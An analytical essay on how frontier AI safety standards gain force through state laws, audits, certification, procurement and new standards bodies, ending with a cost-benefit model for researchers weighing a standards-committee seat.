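A standard can gain legal force in California once a developer writes it into its framework. Suppose a framework says, "We follow the frontier risk standard's rule that we set a release limit before testing." If the developer then tests a model before setting the limit, it has broken its own framework, and California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The developer also may not make materially false statements about its compliance, unless the statements are reasonable and made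 in good faith.

The developer can remove the promise later. It has to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for the justification. The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the revenue threshold and far less for the largest developers. Bad publicity and evidence for later lawsuits may worry them more than the fine.

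Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the California law lets a company admit to doing "essentially nothing" about risks it considers unimportant. The campaign group wants federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results, which would give a committee's text much more power than it has under the California law. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the state's approach on the grounds that the field still lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour and that disclosure can produce the information needed to write them. It also praises the law for aligning with existing standards, but this overstates what the law requires, since a developer only has to describe its approach to them.

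New York's law, the RAISE Act, is slightly more demanding. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" incorporating standards. A one-line answer would be harder to defend, but the developer still chooses the standards. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

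The bill lets a state office require developers to report or publish more information. The office could presumably ask them to list each relevant standard and explain why they do or don't follow it. Such a list would help outsiders, because a developer that rejected a sensible clause would have to give its reasons in public. It isn't clear that the office could make a standard compulsory.

The amendments also weakened New York's law in one respect. The earlier version, as Americans for Responsible Innovation described it, prohibited developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amending bill replaced those provisions with transparency duties modelled on California's. Under the earlier version, courts would have needed some way to judge whether a risk was "unreasonable", so a standard defining the term might have become very important.

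Standards may also influence whom these laws cover. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It must consider "widely accepted" standards and the thresholds that international standards use. The definition in INCITS's frontier project could therefore affect even developers that never adopt the standard, though the legislature would still have to act on the recommendation.

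### What the Illinois auditors will measure

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two states' laws. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that developers must explain their compliance with industry safety standards, though this may be a loose summary of the same duty to describe an approach.

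Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers there must retain an independent third-party auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A California Assembly analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly audits from 2030, giving the young audit industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't require them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final law dropped audits too.

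Illinois auditors would assess whether a developer substantially complies with the Act itself, not with ISO/IEC 42001 or any other technical standard, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), a law firm's note on the bill before the governor signed it. An auditor would check, for example, whether the developer published its framework, put it into practice and reported incidents. If the framework calls for retesting a model whenever it gains a new tool, the auditor can ask for the test records, but there may be nothing to check if the framework doesn't mention new tools.

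The phrase "substantial compliance" doesn't specify how many records an auditor should read, which staff to interview, or what evidence would show that a developer really used a threshold, so two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company. A standard on auditing frontier frameworks could specify these details, and auditors would have reason to use it because it would protect them if somebody later questioned their work. But a committee that starts writing one in 2027 will have little time before the first audits, and auditors may have settled into their own methods by the time it finishes.

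### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies can already hire a certification body to audit them against ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier first reads the company's documents, then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year and repeats the full assessment before renewing the certificate. These rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of management systems in every industry.

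ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets additional requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. They must use people who understand both AI and auditing, and allow enough time for the audit. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against the standard. The general rules for certifiers also forbid them to audit a management system they helped design. These requirements make it less likely that a certifier will issue a certificate after only reading a few policies, but ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't include a safety test for models.

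The audited company also decides much of what the certificate covers. It sets the scope of its management system, so a developer might include the product it sells to businesses but leave out models that only its own researchers use. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore read the scope first. The company can also exclude some of the standard's listed controls if it gives a reason, and it decides how much risk to accept.

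Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, so at least one frontier developer considered one worth having. A certificate is reasonable evidence that a company assigns responsibility for AI risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes, but very weak evidence about whether a particular model could help with a biological attack. A company whose model had that ability could still hold a valid certificate if it had assessed the risk and accepted it under its own criteria.

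### An invented audit finding

This example uses a real clause of ISO/IEC 42001, in paraphrase, and an invented developer:

| Step | What the auditor records |
|---|---|
| Clause | Clause 8.2 requires the organisation to assess AI risks at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and to keep the results. |
| Company rule | The developer's own procedure counts a new tool as a significant change. |
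| Evidence | The release log shows that the model gained a web browser on 3 March. The latest risk assessment dates from 10 January and covers only text. The release manager confirms that nobody repeated it. |
| Nonconformity | The developer made a significant change without assessing the risks, contrary to clause 8.2. |
| Grade | Minor if this was a single lapse; major if it casts doubt on whether the whole risk process works. |
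| Correction | The developer carries out the missing assessment, finds out why the release process didn't prompt one, and adds a step that blocks a release without it. |

The finding is useful because a browser lets a model act on other people's systems, and the developer had released it without considering the possible consequences. The auditor could identify this failure without knowing how dangerous the model was.

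But the developer can close the finding by doing the assessment, concluding that the browser adds little risk, and leaving it switched on. The auditor would check that the developer followed its method and used competent people, but wouldn't normally run their own attack tests. If the developer's procedure hadn't counted new tools as significant changes, the auditor would also have had to argue about what "significant" means. A committee can prevent that argument by naming new tools in the clause, which takes little effort and makes the audit much stronger.

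Auditors also check only samples. Suppose the developer made 20 such changes in a year and skipped the assessment for one. An auditor who checks five at random has a 25% chance of finding the lapse. Audits are therefore much better at finding repeated failures than a single one, but frontier risk could come from a single failure. For the most dangerous changes, a standard could require the auditor to check every one.

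### Buyers, contracts and trade rules

A standard can also spread because customers want it. A bank might require its AI supplier to keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and end the contract if the supplier loses it. Such contract terms are usually private, so it is hard to know how common they are. They also protect the customer's interests, and a bank has much less reason to ask whether a model could help a stranger attack a power grid than whether it leaks data or gives wrong answers.

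Public procurement rules favour standards. The EU's 2014 procurement directive lets public buyers describe what they want by referring to European and international standards, as long as they also accept equivalents. In the US, a 1995 law requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical. A finished INCITS standard on frontier risk could qualify, and a large agency could then ask for compliance with it when buying access to a model. This seems to be one of the more promising routes in the US because it needs no new legislation. However, an agency would have to choose to use it, and a developer that doesn't sell to the government could ignore the standard.

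World Trade Organization rules, which favour international standards, push governments in the same direction. The EU also prefers international texts, and agreements with ISO and IEC let CEN and CENELEC adopt one as a European standard, with or without changes. Hennessy and Mügge counted 82 AI standards that SC 42 had published or was developing in November 2025, about 20 of which overlapped with JTC 21's programme. A clause in one of those 20 could therefore reach providers in Europe without anybody renegotiating it from scratch.

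Europe's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management shows that finished standards don't automatically shape law. Trade rules and adoption agreements favor existing clauses over new ones, but a regulator with a clear legal reason can still reject an existing clause. Adopting an ISO text as a national standard doesn't make it compulsory.

### How long a clause lasts

ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. IEC committees choose how long a text stays unchanged, from 3 to 12 years. At an ISO review, national bodies can vote to confirm, revise or withdraw a standard. Confirming it takes the least work, so a standard that nobody strongly dislikes tends to stay.

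EN 18286 came out in July 2026, so it should be reviewed by July 2031. If the committee then decides to revise it and takes 38 months, as long as the first edition took from the Commission's request to publication, the new text would appear in September 2034. A bad clause could therefore stay in force for more than eight years, though a committee can start a revision or publish an amendment earlier if enough members want one.

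Consensus also protects existing text, because a few persistent supporters can make a clause as hard to remove as it was to add. This helps a researcher who gets a clause adopted early, but somebody has to stay involved, or return for the review, to defend it. An organisation that funds a committee seat for two years and then leaves may lose what it gained.

References in law can keep an old edition in use for even longer. The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, so a new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it too. In their frameworks in California and New York, by contrast, developers can adopt a new edition as soon as it appears and drop an old one almost as quickly.

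Clauses that name a particular test are likely to go out of date first. A researcher could ask the committee to put such details in a separate technical specification, which is easier to replace, and have the main standard refer to the specification's latest edition.

### The medical device precedent

ISO 14971 is a process standard for managing the risks of medical devices. ISO published it in 2000 and revised it in 2007 and 2019. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and judge the remaining risk against criteria they set themselves. The draft of EN 18228 takes much the same approach.

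Regulators in both the EU and the US came to rely on the standard. The EU cites it under its medical device law, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts declarations of conformity with it. The FDA's new quality rules for devices, which took effect in February 2026, incorporate the 2016 edition of a related standard, ISO 13485. That text was ten years old when it became part of American law, so the people who wrote it influenced manufacturers' duties long after they had finished.

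Disputed guidance can stay in a standard for years. The 2007 edition of ISO 14971 included guidance that let manufacturers consider cost when deciding how far to reduce a risk, but EU law at the time required them to reduce risks as far as possible, regardless of cost. The 2012 European edition kept the international text but added annexes listing seven points where that text departed from EU law. The next international edition appeared only in 2019, so for seven years a European manufacturer that read only the main text could misunderstand its legal duty.

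The ISO 14971 precedent supports the claim that process standards can shape regulation for a long time. It is weaker evidence that they prevent harm, because the standard's effect is hard to separate from that of product approvals, lawsuits and better engineering. Regulators can also keep a medical device off the market, and the standard helps manufacturers show them that a device is safe enough to sell. No American state law described here requires frontier developers to get approval before release, so a similar standard would probably have less effect on them.

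## When is a committee seat the best use of a researcher's time?

O'Keefe and colleagues call for safety researchers to join standards committees, but they write in a footnote that they don't consider this "an obvious unalloyed good", because researchers' time is very valuable and shouldn't be reallocated lightly. In another footnote, they warn that setting standards is slow and expensive, and that for some practices the benefits may not justify the time and money.

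Cihon agreed in his comment on the essay. Large companies employ staff, or whole teams, to follow standards organisations, and he thought leading AI developers should do the same. The staff would call on a researcher only for a particular question, such as by inviting them to one meeting or asking them to check a submission. He thought individuals outside the companies could fill the same role for the wider safety community, as Tony Barrett had done with NIST.

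Suppose a charity wants to follow three drafts. Three researchers with one seat each would spend about 1,100 hours a year in total, assuming 372 hours each as in the earlier budget. A full-time specialist could follow all three drafts and ask ten researchers for six hours each, using 60 hours of research time. The charity might not save any money, but it would save researchers' time, which is hardest to replace. The specialist couldn't forward a confidential draft, but could ask colleagues to find flaws in the charity's own proposed wording.

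SaferAI's full-time standards post is close to this arrangement. But Cihon addressed his advice mainly to AI developers, and if only they follow it, companies will be even better represented than they are now. A researcher considering a seat should first find out whether an independent specialist already follows the draft, because helping that person would probably achieve more per hour than taking a seat.

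### NIST and the government institutes

NIST's zero drafts, the initial texts it opens to public comment, are probably the easiest for an outsider to influence, and researchers can discuss them openly with colleagues. NIST plans to pass each draft to a private standards organisation, whose members can change it before they decide whether to publish it, so somebody on the committee still has to defend any good clause that NIST includes.

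The US government's centre for testing AI models is in a weaker position. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so a researcher who can work in either country would probably find more support in the UK.

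Government testers can influence developers without a committee. OpenAI says the American and British institutes' work on capability assessments and biological-misuse safeguards led to concrete improvements in its systems. OpenAI has an interest in describing these partnerships as productive, but its statement is still more direct evidence of influence on a developer's behaviour than there is for any of the committee members discussed earlier.

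Institutes like these could also write standards together. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes three groupings and rates each on responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise:

| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that first signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
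| The US and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A global group modelled on SC 42's membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) |

The paper recommends using all three groups for different kinds of standards. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they don't favour the committee route. The group modelled on SC 42 is rated lowest for speed and expertise, and the paper assigns frontier thresholds to a different group. Its example for the global group is also doubtful, because the paper reports that NIST's 2024 plan listed interpretability among the topics that still needed basic scientific work.

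The first grouping looks less promising than it did in 2024, since it relies partly on an American institute that now has few resources. But if the institutes agreed on a threshold, members of SC 42 could propose it to the committee. An outsider could contribute by working for an institute or by publishing a test that several institutes adopt.

### Appia and the planned Standards Authority

The Appia Foundation mostly works on details that formal standards leave open. If a standard requires "appropriate" testing, an Appia specification could list the evidence an assessor should ask for. The Linux Foundation formed Appia in June 2026 under its Joint Development Foundation, which Cihon had suggested as a possible home for a dedicated AI safety standards body. Appia has a broader purpose, covering conformity assessment for AI models, systems and applications in general.

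Any member of Appia can join the working groups that write its specifications, according to Nemko Digital, whose parent company is a founding member. The 13 founders include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Siemens and Mastercard, but no AI safety charity. A researcher would probably need to work for a member to take part. They could then make a vague clause more demanding in practice by specifying the evidence an assessor must see.

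Appia mainly complements formal standards, but its text could also contribute to them. The Joint Development Foundation has contributed to formal standards before, when its OpenChain specification on open-source licences became an ISO/IEC standard in 2020.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is more likely to compete with formal committees. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) later reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

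*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. They modelled the planned authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is, because US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, and a federal agency oversees it. An authority with neither feature would depend on developers choosing to join and obey it.

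According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself or how to divide that work with the US government's centre.

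The working group had discussed METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers, though it hadn't formally approached everyone on its list. Researchers could therefore have some influence at a senior level, but the membership rules were still unsettled. The group didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. Some in the industry feared the Authority would become a barrier to competitors.

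The Authority's launch doesn't seem to have been confirmed by early December 2026. At a Dublin summit on 14 October, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed creating a standards body, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). OpenAI's leaders again called for common standards among developers in a later post, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Neither report shows that the Authority exists, but the companies' target date hasn't passed yet.

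O'Keefe and colleagues had imagined a new body focused strictly on transformative AI, with freely available texts, very fast updates and honest statements of how much each standard reduces the worst risks. They also wanted it to have ANSI accreditation for credibility. The Authority might achieve the focus and the speed. Accreditation would be harder for a body run by three developers because it requires open participation and a balance of interests, but it would let the Authority produce formal American standards.

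### Faster routes to developers

Companies can agree on rules faster than a committee can. The White House accord of 29 September commits its signatories to meet regularly and develop standards, but it isn't legally binding and has no detailed technical rules for what auditors must test, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. On 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The January deadline is four months after the signing, while EN 18286 took 38 months from request to publication. The obvious way for an outside researcher to take part is to work for an auditor.

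Another option is to work as an embedded assessor inside a developer. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would do this. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the access is much narrower than OpenAI had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

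OpenAI also said that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments. A researcher who has done one would know which kinds of access matter and could later propose a clause requiring them. But the developer can restrict access or end the arrangement, so the researcher may have less independence than on a committee.

Standards work in California may carry the most legal force. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state, not companies, should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that he had already signed SB 813, on independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The baseline standards are only a proposal, but if the state adopts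 them, advising its agencies could affect frontier developers more directly than a seat on JTC 21.

| Venue | Speed | Openness to outsiders | Independence from developers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National committee | Usually years | Open to members and nominees, but drafts are confidential | Mixed | Strong in the EU after citation, but not yet for frontier models |
| NIST zero drafts | Faster at first, but the formal process follows | Anyone can comment | Fairly high, though developers comment too | None directly |
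| CAISSI | Could be fast, but short of staff and money | No clear public route | Government-run, with concerns about political influence | None directly |
| Other government institutes | Potentially fast | Mainly through jobs and shared research | Fairly high | Depends on the country, usually none directly |
| Appia | Too early to judge | Members write the text | Low to mixed | None directly, though contracts could require it |
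| Standards Authority | Fast, if it launches | Undecided | Low | None under the current plan |

### An illustrative break-even

The calculation below compares a seat with cheaper ways to influence the same clause. All its inputs are assumptions, including the 372 hours a year from the earlier German example. Suppose a researcher spends one year on a single clause, with:

- a 20% chance that the committee adopts the clause because of the researcher's work;
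- a 10% chance that an adopted clause binds a frontier developer, whether through law, a contract or the developer's own published framework;
- an effect worth 20,000 hours if it does, meaning that the clause reduces risk as much as 20,000 hours of the researcher's usual work, or about 11 full-time years.

The expected benefit is 0.20 × 0.10 × 20,000 = 400 hours, just above the 372 hours it costs. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

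| Assumption changed | Low case | Expected benefit | High case | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 10% | 200 hours | 40% | 800 hours |
| Chance of binding a frontier developer | 1% | 40 hours | 40% | 1,600 hours |
| Effect if it binds | 5,000 hours | 100 hours | 50,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

Doubling any of the three factors doubles the benefit, so the answer depends most on the factor with the widest range. With these ranges, that is the chance that the clause binds a frontier developer. It could be around 1% for a clause in a European standard for high-risk systems, and far higher for one in a frontier standard that several developers promise to follow. Someone who thinks the clause's effect is even more uncertain could reasonably disagree. But the researcher can partly check the chance of binding a developer before joining, by looking at whom the draft addresses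 and which laws or contracts might refer to it.

The three factors also affect each other. If the chance of binding stays at 10%, a mild clause with a 60% chance of adoption and an effect of 2,000 hours might have an expected effect of 120 hours. A strict clause with a 5% chance of adoption and an effect of 50,000 hours might have an expected effect of 250 hours. Neither is enough to justify a year on the committee.

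A researcher can also give the text to a sitting member or submit a public comment. Assume that supplying text takes 40 hours and has an 8% chance of success, while a comment takes 16 hours and has a 2% chance. The effect stays at 20,000 hours. The net benefit, after subtracting the researcher's hours, is then:

| Chance of binding a frontier developer | Committee seat | Text for a sitting member | Public comment |
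|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −332 hours | −24 hours | −12 hours |
| 10% | +28 hours | +120 hours | +24 hours |
| 20% | +428 hours | +280 hours | +64 hours |

If a standard has a 1% chance of becoming binding, the researcher should do something else. At 10%, supplying text is the best choice, even though it succeeds less than half as often as a seat. Above about 14%, a seat is better than supplying text.

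If one clause takes three years, the seat requires 1,116 hours and comes out far worse at 10%. But the model leaves out that a member may also work on several clauses, block harmful changes and learn things that help later. Supplying text only works if somebody else has a seat, and the model doesn't count that person's time. The results are therefore most useful for comparing drafts, since any one seat could be worth much more or less than they suggest.

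### Choosing between the options

Joining a committee makes most sense when a draft addresses frontier developers, is still at an early stage, and has no independent safety specialist working on it. The researcher also needs an employer willing to fund several years of committee work. For a researcher in the US, INCITS 594202x, the frontier risk project, seems the best current candidate, though it is unclear how many developers will adopt the result.

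A researcher with one narrow correction should usually comment from outside the committee, especially on a zero draft or a European text at enquiry. Commenting also suits researchers who want to keep criticising the process publicly.

A researcher who has developed a good test but dislikes negotiation should look for a sitting committee member who can use it. The two should agree at the start what the member needs, because a 40-page paper is much less useful to a committee than two clauses with a reason for each. The researcher can then answer technical questions when the committee gets stuck.

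Researchers should hold off on joining a committee if their method isn't ready, if the draft is unlikely to affect frontier developers, or if the committee has already settled the clauses they care about. So should researchers with a much better offer, such as a job testing unreleased models at a government institute. They could join a committee later with evidence from those tests.
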